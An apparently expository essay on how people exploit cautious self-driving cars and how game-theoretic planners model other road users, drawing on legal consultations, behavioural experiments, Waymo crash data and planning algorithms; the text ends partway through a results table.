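The car that sometimes refuses to yield hits fewer people than the one that always tries to, but only because the risk that it won't stop keeps nearly everyone at the kerb. If more than a quarter of pedestrians stepped out anyway, it would hit more people than the other car.

A fugitive choosing which bridge to cross needs to choose at random, because the pursuer wins by guessing correctly. But when players want to coordinate, unpredictability hurts them both, as it would if drivers chose at random which side of the road to use. Most people near a self-driving car aren't trying to exploit it, and they stay safe partly by knowing what it will do.

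### Objections to threatening road users

In 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, asked whether self-driving cars should ever "edge through" pedestrians, which might injure someone who didn't move. They pointed out that a human driver would know not to do this to people gathered around a casualty in the road, but an automated system might do it.

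The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart analysed answers from 125 respondents, of whom around 60 were strongly opposed. Many worried about people who are deaf, blind or unable to move out of the way quickly. A threat deters only people who can perceive it and respond, so people who can't would make up a disproportionate share of the injured. Others objected to giving cars priority over people in cities.

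About 30 respondents were in favour, mostly with restrictions. Fox replied that a vehicle needs a credible threat to make any progress, and that it would carry out the threat extremely rarely. Others observed that people who step in front of human drivers already accept some risk. The Freight Transport Association would have allowed edging only towards moving pedestrians, since they could get past the vehicle. Apollo Vehicle Safety distinguished edging forward to encourage people to move from deliberately letting the car touch them.

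Apollo's distinction also matters for criminal responsibility. Camara and Fox warn that if a car killed someone because of a deliberate programming decision, the death might count as premeditated under the law. A chance constraint counts collisions regardless of cause. The car in the table that refuses to yield 0.2% of the time has a collision risk of 0.01% per encounter, well within the limit of 0.1%, so the constraint alone wouldn't rule it out.

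Deliberately causing discomfort avoids most of the physical danger but is still open to objection. Norbury, in *Response to the Law Commissions ‘joint preliminary consultation paper’ on Automated Vehicles*, sets out the view of the Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety, a British charity, that automated vehicles must make vulnerable road users feel safe, for example by not passing close to them except in an emergency. Camara and Fox accept that the legal status of even small deliberate penalties is unclear. They compare such penalties to an experiment in which Facebook showed some users negative news stories without their consent, which drew wide criticism in 2014.

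Some respondents wanted to leave penalties to the courts by making it an offence to obstruct a self-driving car. The car's sensors could supply the evidence. Obstructing free passage along a highway is already an offence in Britain. In the crossing example, a fine that feels like losing 20 would deter people if more than one in 20 crossings led to a fine, and the car could keep yielding every time. The walking and cycling charity Sustrans opposed any new law against crossing the road where one likes. A group of rights-of-way managers added that most rural roads have no footway, so people have to walk in the road.

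## Whether people exploit cautious machines

Millard-Ball predicted that people would step out in front of cars that always yield, but he had no observations of anyone doing so. In the online bridge game, most participants took advantage of a program that backed off. That experiment had no human driver for comparison, so it doesn't show whether people treat a cautious machine differently from a cautious person.

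### Games against people and AI agents

In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues compared how people treat humans and AI agents in nine online experiments with nearly 2,000 people. Each participant played a short game for money with either an anonymous human or an AI agent, and knew which. In the first four experiments, the AI agents cooperated as often as human players had in the same game, so any difference in how people treated the two kinds of partner came from knowing that one was a machine.

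One of the games was a mild version of chicken. If both players yield, each gets 70 points. If only one yields, that player gets 20 and the other gets 100. If neither yields, both get nothing. Another was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both act selfishly. In the trust game, the second player learns that the first has taken a risk by cooperating, and then either splits 140 points evenly or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing.

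| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected the human to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |

None of the differences between the last two columns is statistically significant, which is evidence against the explanation that people cooperated less with AI because they expected it to be selfish. Among those who expected their partner to yield in chicken, 73% yielded to a human and 57% to an AI.

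A fourth game tested whether people simply wanted to beat a machine. In the stag hunt, two players who cooperate get 100 points each, while a player who defects gets only 50 but leaves a cooperating partner with nothing. The cooperation rate was 80% with AI and 86% with humans, which is not a significant difference. People mostly didn't give up points to finish ahead of the AI, though they took advantage of it when doing so earned them more.

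The trust result is far too large to be due to chance. The results for chicken and the prisoner's dilemma are less secure. Karpus and colleagues tested only whether people cooperated less with AI, which gave p-values of 0.025 and 0.028. Testing for a difference in either direction would double these to just above the usual 0.05 threshold. When the researchers repeated the trust game with different descriptions of the AI, people exploited it again. When they repeated the chicken game, more people yielded to the AI than before. They attribute this partly to weaker exploitation and partly to people being generally more cautious during the pandemic.

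In the ninth experiment, the partner could do the participant a favour without gaining any extra reward. Of the participants who received the favour, 43% returned it when the partner was a human and 22% when the partner was an AI. Those who exploited the AI also felt less guilty than those who exploited a person.

Exploitation is much safer in this version of chicken than on a road. If the partner yields with probability p, staying on course earns 100p points on average and yielding earns 20 + 50p, so a selfish player does better by staying on course whenever p is above 40%. The AI yielded about 69% of the time, so staying on course earned 69 points on average and yielding earned 54.5. In the earlier pedestrian example, stepping out was worthwhile only if the car yielded more than 99.9% of the time. A crash in the laboratory game lost a player only 20 points, or 40 cents, compared with yielding.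 Even so, more than half of the participants yielded to the AI.

Unlike an occupied robotaxi, the AI partner in the laboratory also had no passengers. In some of the repeated experiments, the researchers told participants that the AI was earning money for an institution, and people still exploited it in the trust game. But the researchers acknowledge that a loss to an institution is not the same as a loss to a particular person. Someone who feels no guilt about delaying a robotaxi might feel some about delaying its passenger.

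### Japan and the United States

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), gave two of the same games to 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants. They had predicted that people in Japan would exploit AI too, though perhaps less, but found no clear evidence of exploitation.

| | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner | US, human partner | US, AI partner |
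|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

The ten-point difference in the Japanese trust game is not statistically significant, but a sample of this size could easily miss a small effect. The evidence that the countries differ is stronger. With the two games combined, the drop in cooperation with AI was significantly smaller in Japan than in the United States (p = 0.008).

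People in Japan who had exploited a cooperative AI also reported more guilt than those in the United States, averaging 2.5 versus 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers mention the Japanese tradition of attributing souls to objects as a possible reason, but they didn't test it, and they cite surveys in which people in Japan viewed robots less favourably than people in Western countries did. They collected the Japanese data in the summer of 2021, before most people had used a chatbot.

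If the difference extends to driving, encounters recorded in Phoenix are not exchangeable with encounters in Tokyo, even with identical car software and road layouts. The makers would need to recalibrate for each country.

### When a crash is no longer possible

A car that prevents collisions also changes the risks its own driver faces. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) studied this in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, with 300 people who drove small robot cars over the internet. In pairs, they drove towards each other on a narrow road ten times in a row. Each driver could go straight or pull onto the verge, where the car lost 75% of its speed. Drivers earned more the sooner they reached the far end, up to $1.50 a round.

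In some pairs, both cars had automatic steering that swerved onto the verge at the last moment. Suppose a driver gets b for a clear run, loses c by pulling over by hand, and loses c* if the car swerves automatically. A driver who pulls over gets b − c whatever the other driver does. A driver who goes straight gets b if the other pulls over, and b − c* if neither does. As long as c* is no greater than c, going straight is never worse than pulling over. Without the automatic steering, two drivers who went straight would crash and get nothing.

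The participants responded as this calculation predicts. With manual driving and no way to communicate, one driver gave way to the other in 34.6% of rounds. With automatic steering, this fell to 4.7%. Drivers who could send each other "Go ahead" and "Thank you" took turns giving way in 24.7% of rounds with manual driving, but never did so with automatic steering.

Drivers with automatic steering lost this courtesy but still reached the far end 2.5 seconds sooner on average than those driving manually, and they crashed less often. This was possible because the verge let both cars keep moving. A pedestrian crossing has no equivalent, so either the car or the pedestrian has to wait.

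In a version of the experiment closer to that situation, Shirado and colleagues also gave some cars automatic braking, which stopped each car once before the automatic swerve. Many people still drove straight at each other, knowing that they couldn't crash head-on, and the stops made them slower than drivers with no assistance. But automatic braking without the steering increased how often one driver gave way, to 48.6% of rounds, perhaps because the pause gave people time to work out what the other driver intended.

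After five rounds, the researchers switched off the automatic steering for 15 pairs and told both drivers, but the drivers didn't give way significantly more often afterwards. Recalibration methods assume that people respond to the policy a car has now, but these drivers seem to have kept habits from the previous one. Fifteen pairs over five rounds is little evidence about how long such habits last. The drivers also faced other people throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how they would treat a driverless car.

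### Simulated junctions

Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, analysed an experiment in which 50 New York drivers met an automated car at a virtual four-way junction. The car matched each driver's speed so that both arrived at about the same time. It either always yielded, never yielded, or imitated recorded human drivers. The table shows how often the human driver crossed first.

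| The car's policy | When the car had right of way | When right of way was unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 54 of 75 (72%) | 36 of 49 (73%) |
| Imitates human drivers | 34 of 75 (45%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Never yields | 3 of 71 (4%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |

The order in which people crossed clearly depended on the car's policy. This is weaker evidence of exploitation, because a car that stops when it has right of way lets the other driver go first. The counts don't distinguish drivers who expected the car to stop from those who went because it had already stopped.

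Ma and Zhang, in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* (2022), used a questionnaire to pick 12 aggressive, 12 moderate and 12 defensive drivers. The participants watched videos of automated cars driving cautiously, then chose what to do in four new situations, such as turning left across the path of an oncoming car. The aggressive drivers were more likely to push ahead of an automated car than of a human-driven one, while the defensive drivers did not distinguish between the two.

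These were only stated intentions from a small group. But if the pattern holds on the road, an average over all drivers hides it. A strict chance constraint depends heavily on the few people who take the largest risks, who may also change their behaviour the most.

A British trial found a smaller effect. Road Safety GB's *Majority of human drivers don’t ‘bully’ autonomous vehicles* (2017) reports on a Transport Research Laboratory simulator study set in a virtual copy of London's Greenwich Peninsula. The researchers varied the proportion of automated cars in the traffic. Most drivers overtook and pulled out much as they always did. A few accepted smaller gaps at junctions when more of the traffic was automated, and some of them said they felt more confident about pulling out in front of an automated car. But drivers didn't necessarily pull out in front of automated cars more readily than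 ordinary ones.

The laboratory suggested that people found automated cars hard to recognise or didn't yet know how they behaved. In Ma and Zhang's videos, the automated cars were purple and the human-driven ones blue, and the researchers told participants which they were about to meet, so the two results are compatible. The behaviour of the British drivers who took smaller gaps also suggests a different danger. Someone who gets used to cautious cars but can't pick them out may start pulling out in front of human drivers too, who are less likely to stop in time.

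Waymo's cars are easier to recognise because their sensors are visible. In InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her*, a driver says she goes first at stop signs even when it isn't her turn, because she knows the Waymo will stop. This is a clear case of strategic behaviour, but one driver's account doesn't show how common it is.

### Cut-ins in front of Waymo cars

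Alhuraish and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence from real traffic in their comparison of cut-ins. They found a median gap of 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres in front of nearby human-driven vehicles, measured at the moment of entry from the entering vehicle's rear bumper to the front of the vehicle behind.

Drivers cut in on the Waymo at higher speeds, but this explains little of the difference. When the vehicle behind was travelling at 40–65 km/h, the medians were 7.51 metres (291 cut-ins) and 9.25 metres (1,007 cut-ins).

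The two sets of gaps still overlap a great deal. In a random pair of cut-ins, one of each kind, the gap in front of the Waymo would be smaller about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

The totals, 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo and 3,172 in front of human-driven vehicles, also do not show whether drivers cut in on Waymo cars more or less often. Each scene contains one Waymo, which made the recording, and possibly many other vehicles. The Waymo had more cut-ins per vehicle if scenes averaged more than about 4.5 eligible human-driven vehicles, and fewer if the average was lower.

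#### Whether the smaller gaps were more dangerous

A short gap is most dangerous when it is shrinking. Vehicles that cut in on the Waymo were typically 6.9 km/h faster than it was, compared with 3.83 km/h for cut-ins on human drivers. Alhuraish and colleagues call this a higher closing speed and treat it as evidence that drivers exploit the Waymo. But they define the difference as the entering vehicle's speed minus the speed of the vehicle behind, so a positive value means the gap was growing. In 645 of the 706 cases, the Waymo was not closing in on the other vehicle when that vehicle entered the lane.

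In a rough calculation from the medians, if both vehicles held their speeds for two seconds, the gap in front of the Waymo would grow from 7.58 metres to about 11.4, and the gap in front of a human driver would grow from 9.57 metres to about 11.7. The two gaps would be equal after 2.3 seconds.

The calculation fails if the driver entering the lane brakes. Alhuraish and colleagues describe a case in which this happened. The gap shrank from 12 metres to 5, and the Waymo came within 1.1 seconds of a collision, given the vehicles' speeds at that moment. They call the case representative, but the Waymo was already closing in at 3 metres per second when the other vehicle entered its lane. The Waymo was closing in like this in fewer than one in ten of their cases.

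Gaps under 5 metres may have been rare in front of the Waymo more because of how the researchers chose their data than because drivers held back. They used only scenes in which the Waymo travelled at 18 km/h or more for at least five seconds, but did not apply this condition to the human-driven vehicles. Some of those vehicles may have been in slow queues, where small gaps are normal.

One of the measurements also looks wrong. The median of the smallest distance during each lane change is 12.1 metres for the Waymo, but the median gap at entry is 7.58 metres. The smallest distance can't exceed the distance at entry if both come from the same lane change, so the researchers must have calculated at least one figure differently from how they describe it.

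#### Whether drivers were exploiting the Waymo

Waymo cars leave more room ahead than human drivers do, so other drivers can cut in where a human driver would have left no space. Cut-ins in front of Waymo cars may therefore include different kinds of manoeuvre from cut-ins in front of human drivers.

If drivers have instead judged the Waymo's braking correctly, a small difference in reaction time would justify the smaller gaps. At the speeds in the study, a vehicle covers two metres in about 0.16 seconds, so if a Waymo starts braking that much sooner than a person would, and brakes as hard, a gap two metres smaller is just as safe. Drivers who had noticed this would still have changed their behaviour because of the car's policy, but the change would not have made a crash more likely.

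The dataset dates from 2021, and Waymo opened its San Francisco service to the public in 2022. Many of the recorded drivers had seen far fewer of these cars than people in the city have now. The study therefore can't establish how people behave after years of sharing the road with robotaxis, and the difference it measured could be smaller or larger today.

### Following an automated car

Three earlier studies looked at what drivers do near an automated car, mostly while following one. In a 2022 field experiment, Soni, Reddy and colleagues found that people accepted smaller gaps around an automated vehicle and followed it more closely. According to a summary by Alhuraish and colleagues, the researchers explicitly attributed this to people exploiting the vehicle's defensive driving. The experiment is stronger evidence about causes than the Waymo recordings because the researchers arranged the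 encounters.

Also in 2022, Wen and colleagues analyzed Waymo recordings of ordinary traffic and found that drivers left a shorter time gap and drove more erratically when the vehicle ahead was automated.

Accounts of the third study, by Rahmati and colleagues (2019), conflict. Alhuraish and colleagues write that it found shorter following times and more variable speeds behind an automated car. Ma and Zhang cite it as finding that people drive more smoothly behind automated cars and have more time before a collision. The shorter following times and longer times to collision may be compatible, because time to collision is the distance divided by the closing speed, so it can rise even as the distance falls. For example, a driver 20 metres behind and closing at 2 metres per second has 10 seconds, while one 15 metres behind and closing at 1 metre per second has 15. But more variable speeds are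 hard to reconcile with smoother driving.

Following closely also gains a driver little. It doesn't get them past the automated car, and they risk hitting it if it brakes suddenly. Trust in smooth braking therefore explains shorter following distances better than a plan to exploit the car's caution does.

### Waymo's more assertive driving

Waymo has since been making its cars "confidently assertive", according to Bindley (2025) in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told her that this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco because the city gets so busy, and that cars that are too passive become disruptive.

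Waymo's cars have changed most clearly at four-way stops. Bindley recalls in NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that when a Waymo and another driver arrived together, the Waymo would always let the other go. Now a Waymo that gets there first is more likely to take its turn. The cars also cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, and one man noticed a Waymo accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front.

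Police in San Bruno pulled over a Waymo for an illegal U-turn, and a resident passed on a friend's account of one rolling through a stop. Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully and follow the rules of the road. Ludwick wouldn't discuss individual incidents, so nobody outside the company can say whether the new policy caused them.

The company's stated reason is that passive cars disrupt traffic, which slows the cars and everyone around them. That doesn't imply that people exploited them. One regular rider told Bindley that her Waymo was once stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while someone unloaded furniture. The Waymo was too cautious to drive around, but nobody was taking advantage of it.

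Such a change also affects the evidence about other drivers, because the cut-in study describes how people responded to an earlier, more cautious Waymo. A driver who has learned to go first at every stop sign may now meet a car that doesn't wait, much as participants in the walk-in simulator met a car whose light wrongly signaled that it was yielding. Drivers who haven't noticed the change would be most at risk just after it.

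### The crash record

If exploitation were causing many injuries, it should show up in crash statistics. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Including crashes that were other people's fault, they had 82% fewer crashes with any injury, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death, than the company estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

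The improvement varies by type of crash.

| Injury crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Pedestrians who stepped out recklessly and drivers who pushed ahead at junctions would add to the figures in the first two rows, but those rows show the largest improvements. Any increase in such behaviour has evidently not outweighed the cars' better driving.

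Rear-end crashes have fallen least, and they account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study, found that Waymo cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. Drivers following Waymo cars too closely could partly explain the smaller reduction. But one would expect this figure to improve least even if nobody had changed their behaviour, because a car waiting at a red light can do little about someone who fails to stop behind it.

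Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, read the report of each crash and judged whether an ordinary driver would have told the police about it. On this basis, Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, so it describes the more cautious cars.

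Waymo's own figures give some indication of what happened afterwards. In December 2025, the company cited 100 million driverless miles and 91% fewer serious crashes. By June 2026, the figures were 271.3 million and 95%, so most of the miles in the later record are recent, and the record got no worse. But it contains only about three serious crashes, too few to reliably show a moderate change in the rate. Waymo has also changed its software gradually and expanded its service, so a clean before-and-after comparison is impossible.

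Small numbers can also mislead in the other direction. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, discusses a report that Waymo cars are more dangerous than New York's professional ride-hail drivers. One crash in San Francisco makes up a third of the report's statistical case. A Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light, killing someone in one of them, and that car then bumped an empty Waymo.

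### Coverage, safety and progress

Both crash records compare Waymo's cars with human drivers rather than with a certified limit. Waymo's rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. If a regulator had certified the cars for at most 0.5, they would still be over the limit. The records therefore show no loss of safety compared with human driving, but they can't show whether other people's adaptation to the cars has made them less safe than their makers calculated.

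Whether coverage falls or rises in front of the Waymo depends on where the prediction region starts. If the makers calibrate on cut-ins in front of human drivers and predict a gap of at least 10 metres, the region covers 48.2% of those cut-ins but only 32% of the ones in front of the Waymo. If the region starts at 5 metres, it covers 85.6% of the first group and 90.9% of the second. The 5-metre region is closer to what a designer would use, because a safety margin has to allow for the smallest gaps. If at most 0.1% of cut-ins may fall outside the region, the data provide almost no evidence either way, because fewer than one in 706 would fall outside even if the guarantee were exact.

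The best evidence that cautious cars lose out is that their trips are slower, although cut-ins in moving traffic probably add little to the delay. A Waymo that follows two seconds behind the vehicle ahead loses at most about 2.4 seconds when another car moves in at 45 km/h, so ten cut-ins would delay a trip by less than half a minute. Stop signs and crossings can cause much longer delays, because several drivers in a row can go out of turn while the car waits. Waymo considered passivity enough of a problem to change its cars' policy. It has not published how much of the delay came from people taking advantage of the cars and how much came from the cars' own hesitation.

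## Driving models that treat other road users as players

A car that pushes ahead needs to tell when another driver will give way and when pushing would cause a crash. Since about 2016, researchers have built planners for this that treat other road users as players in a game, each with their own aims. These planners rely on a response model, an assumption about how other agents will react to each policy the car might adopt.

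An ordinary planner predicts that other road users will behave the same way whatever the car does, so in dense traffic it may never find a gap. A planner with a response model can find gaps that will open only if the car starts to move. In principle, a response model also solves the problem in the crossing example, because it predicts how people will change their behaviour when the policy changes.

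### A merge as a game

Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, call merging from a slip road a classic setting for a two-player game. The lane is about to end, and the car often faces a single driver who may or may not yield. In an invented example, the car can merge ahead of that driver or wait, and the driver can slow down or maintain speed. The car's payoff comes first in each cell.

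| | Driver slows down | Driver keeps speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Car merges ahead** | 2, −1 | −10, −2 |
| **Car waits** | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The −10 stands for hard braking and a possible crash. The driver minds that outcome less than the car's makers do, perhaps because the driver trusts the car to brake. Slowing down is worth 1 more to the driver than keeping speed if the car merges ahead, and 1 less if the car waits. Like the game of chicken, this game has one equilibrium in which the car goes first and another in which the driver does.

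### Planning on the driver's best response

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, made the car a leader and the driver a follower. If u is the car's plan and v is the driver's, the car chooses

u* = argmax over u of R_car(u, v*(u)),
where v*(u) = argmax over v of R_driver(u, v).

The second line gives the driver's best response to each of the car's plans, and the first selects the plan that is best for the car given that response. In the example, the driver slows down if the car merges ahead, which gives the car a reward of 2. Waiting gives it 0, so the car merges.

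The function R_driver comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards that would explain recorded driving. With this planner, the car merged in front of people to slow them down and blocked two lanes to move them into a third. At a junction, it backed up slightly to get the other driver to go first. Nobody had programmed these moves. In a user study, they seemed to change people's driving as planned.

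The car in these examples exploits the human driver's wish to avoid a crash, much as people exploit robotaxis' programming to avoid crashes. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warned that game-theoretic planners were starting to make cars more aggressive. It proposed building courtesy into the planner and found that courtesy helped explain how people drive in recorded traffic.

Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, objected that a driver modelled as a pure follower has to know the car's path in advance and accept it as fixed. Real drivers see only what the car is doing now, and they also try to influence the car. In one simulation, the researchers tested a planner that modelled the driver as knowing the car's path, while the simulated driver held a constant speed of 24 metres per second. The planner kept predicting that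 the driver would speed up and get out of the way, and the car had to brake abruptly.

Their own planner has two layers. The upper layer solves a simplified game over the next five seconds, in which the driver reacts at each half-second step to the car's current action. The lower layer plans the exact path for the next half-second, using the upper layer's estimate of how good each resulting position would be. In a difficult merge that started with the car behind the driver, this planner overtook and merged in front, while the lower layer alone overtook but never merged. When the researchers added the 2016 method's calculation of how the car's path influences the driver, the car tried to merge before it finished overtaking and hit the other vehicle.

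The upper layer stores a value for every combination of positions and speeds, about 227,000 in its more detailed version. Adding one more driver at the same resolution would raise that to about 4 billion, so Fisac and colleagues considered only pairs of vehicles. Later planners limited the number of players. In *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025) use a graph of who affects whom to pick a few road users as players. They report less unnecessary waiting than with separate games against each neighbour.

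### Noisy rationality

Fisac and colleagues also let the driver make mistakes. In a noisily rational model, people choose better options more often but not always. The chance that the driver picks action v after the car picks u is

P(v | u) = exp(β Q(u, v)) / Σ exp(β Q(u, v′)),

where Q is how much the action is worth to the driver, and the sum runs over all the driver's actions. The parameter β sets how rational the driver is. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the driver almost always picks the best one. With two options, one worth Δ more than the other, the chance of picking the worse one is

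1 / (1 + e^(βΔ)).

In the merging example, Δ is 1. Suppose the car's crash risk must be at most 0.1% per merge, and that the car crashes in 1% of the merges where the driver refuses to yield.

| β | Driver refuses to yield | Car's payoff for merging ahead | Car's payoff for waiting | Crash risk if it merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −4.0 | −0.50 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 27% | −1.2 | −0.27 | 0.27% |
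| 2 | 12% | 0.6 | −0.12 | 0.12% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 1.4 | −0.05 | 0.05% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 1.9 | −0.01 | 0.007% |

A planner that only maximises its payoff merges ahead once β exceeds about 1.5, but merging ahead stays within the crash limit only when β exceeds about 2.2. If the makers assume a β of 5 and drivers really have a β of 1, the true risk is 40 times the certified risk, even if everything else about the car, the road and the payoffs is as assumed.

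Fisac and colleagues saw a similar switch in their simulations. With β at 1, the car overtook the driver, and with β below 0.3 it stayed behind. The two sets of β values aren't comparable, because β only has meaning relative to the scale of the payoffs. Doubling every payoff and halving β gives the same predictions.

The makers can estimate β from records. If 3% of drivers refused to yield when yielding was worth 1 more than refusing, β is about 3.5. The formula then predicts that only 0.1% would refuse if yielding were worth 2 more. Response models are useful because they can make such predictions for policies that nobody has tried. But the records contain no merges where yielding was worth 2 more, so the 0.1% depends entirely on the exponential formula being right.

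### Solving for an equilibrium

Leader-follower planning gives the car the first move. In a Nash game, named after the mathematician John Nash, nobody has that privilege, and the planner looks for an equilibrium in the sense defined earlier. If J_i is player i's cost and γ_i is its policy, a set of policies marked with stars is an equilibrium when

J_i(γ_i*, γ_others*) ≤ J_i(γ_i, γ_others*)

for every player i and every other policy γ_i that the player could adopt.

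Finding such policies for vehicles that can steer and accelerate at every moment is usually too slow to do while driving. Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, introduced a faster approximate method, known as iLQGames:

1. Guess a policy for every player and simulate the next few seconds.
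2. Near the simulated paths, replace the equations of motion with linear ones and the players' costs with quadratic ones.
3. Solve this simpler game exactly.
4. Move every policy a small step towards the solution, and repeat until the paths stop changing.

The method solved the game between two cars and a pedestrian at a junction in under a quarter of a second on a 2017 laptop. It also ran on a small robot that crossed a room with two people in it. One person made a sharp turn that the robot's planner had not predicted, and the robot changed course to keep its distance. It could do this because it solved a new game every quarter of a second.

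Fridovich-Keil and colleagues can't guarantee that their iterative method converges. When it does, the result is an equilibrium of the simplified game, but not always of the original. The result also depends on the starting guess. They simulated three people trying to swap places in a narrow hallway, using 500 random starting guesses. Almost all the runs ended in one of three patterns, which differed in who made room for whom. In five runs, people passed within half a metre of one another, although the game penalised distances under a metre.

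### Level-k reasoning

An equilibrium requires each player to expect what the others will actually do. Level-k models assume that people think only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player follows a simple rule without considering how others will respond, and a level-k player plays a best response to level k − 1:

a_i(k) = argmax over a of R_i(a, a_others(k − 1)).

*Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019) defines a level-0 driver as an aggressive one who assumes that everyone else will yield. In the merging example, that driver keeps speed. A level-1 car predicts this and waits. A level-2 car predicts that the driver is level 1 and will slow down because they expect the car to push in. The level-2 car therefore merges ahead, but if the driver is actually level 0, neither the car nor the driver gives way.

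Level 2 therefore produces much the same behaviour as level 0, so *Adaptive Robust Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) leaves it out. Most of these models stop at level 2. *An Interaction-aware Evaluation Method for Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) justifies this with an economics experiment in which people rarely reasoned any further. *Act to Reason* (2021) instead models drivers who switch level as the traffic around them changes, using a highway merge built from recordings of a Californian motorway.

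Level-k models avoid the problem of multiple equilibria because each level has a definite prediction. But the prediction depends on what level-0 drivers are assumed to do, and researchers disagree about that. In the adaptive planner from 2019, level-0 drivers treat other vehicles as stationary obstacles rather than expecting them to yield.

### Estimating what a driver wants

All these planners need the driver's payoffs, which the car can't observe. Inverse reinforcement learning gives an average over recorded drivers, but the next driver may be more generous or more impatient than average. Social value orientation, a measure from social psychology, captures part of this difference in a single angle φ:

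driver's total reward = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × the other's reward.

At 0° the driver is purely selfish, at 45° they weigh their own reward and the other person's equally, and at 90° they care only about the other person's. A negative angle means they gain from the other person's loss.

A planner from 2019 estimated this angle for each driver from their past motion, then used it to predict their behavior in highway merges and left turns across traffic. Using the angle reduced its prediction error by 25%. Researchers then combined the idea with level-k models, so that simulated drivers could vary smoothly in selfishness as well as in level of reasoning.

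In the merging example, the value to the driver of yielding rather than keeping speed is

cos φ + 12 sin φ,

because yielding saves the driver 1 and the car 12. A driver with an angle of 20° gains about 5 from yielding, compared with 1 for a selfish driver. Below about −5° the driver prefers not to yield at all. That driver is an adversary, and a planner that considers only angles from 0° to 90° has no way to represent them.

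Selfishness and rationality are also hard to estimate separately. A considerate driver with φ = 20° and β = 1 refuses to yield about 0.6% of the time, and a selfish driver with β = 5 refuses 0.7% of the time, so records of merges in which the car went first aren't realistically enough to distinguish them. If the car waits, the considerate driver slows needlessly in 22% of cases, while the selfish one hardly ever does.

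One reply is that the car can experiment. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) describes a simulated car that manoeuvres to find out how fast the driver behind wants to go. A passive car wrongly concludes that the driver wants to match its speed, because nothing prompts the driver to show a preference for going faster. The simulated car then slows in front of drivers who want to exceed 23 metres per second, which makes them change lanes.

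Probing, such as slowing down in front of people to see how they react, can reveal preferences that are missing from ordinary records. But people may resent being probed or learn to recognise it, and a car that meets a driver for five seconds has time for very few experiments.

### A chance constraint inside a game

The games described so far maximise payoffs and put no limit on the probability of harm. Ren, Salizzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Chance-constrained Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games for Multi-robot Interaction under Uncertainty*, add such a limit. Each robot minimises its own cost, and all of them share the constraint

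P(no collision, lane departure or speeding at any time) ≥ 1 − α.

The only randomness is Gaussian noise in the vehicles' motion. As in the single-car case, the planner divides α among the time steps and turns each share into a margin. It then looks for a generalised Nash equilibrium, an equilibrium among policies that respect the shared constraint.

The algorithm finds one by putting a price λ on each constraint. It solves the game with the prices added to everyone's costs, checks the expected paths, and updates each price:

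λ_new = max(0, λ + η × violation),

where η is a step size and the violation is negative if there is room to spare. A broken constraint becomes more expensive until the players keep to it.

Ren and colleagues prove that the policies converge to an equilibrium at which the chance constraint holds. They can't guarantee that it holds after any finite number of rounds, and a real planner only has time for finitely many. The proof also needs a technical condition, which is satisfied, for example, if each player has some policy that meets the constraint with a margin, whatever policies the others adopt. They say this requirement appears too strong for their setting.

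The simulation of three cars at a crossroads ran 100 times with α at 5%. For comparison, another planner controlled one car and treated the other two as obstacles.

| | Game planner | Single-car planner |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a collision | 2% | 0% |
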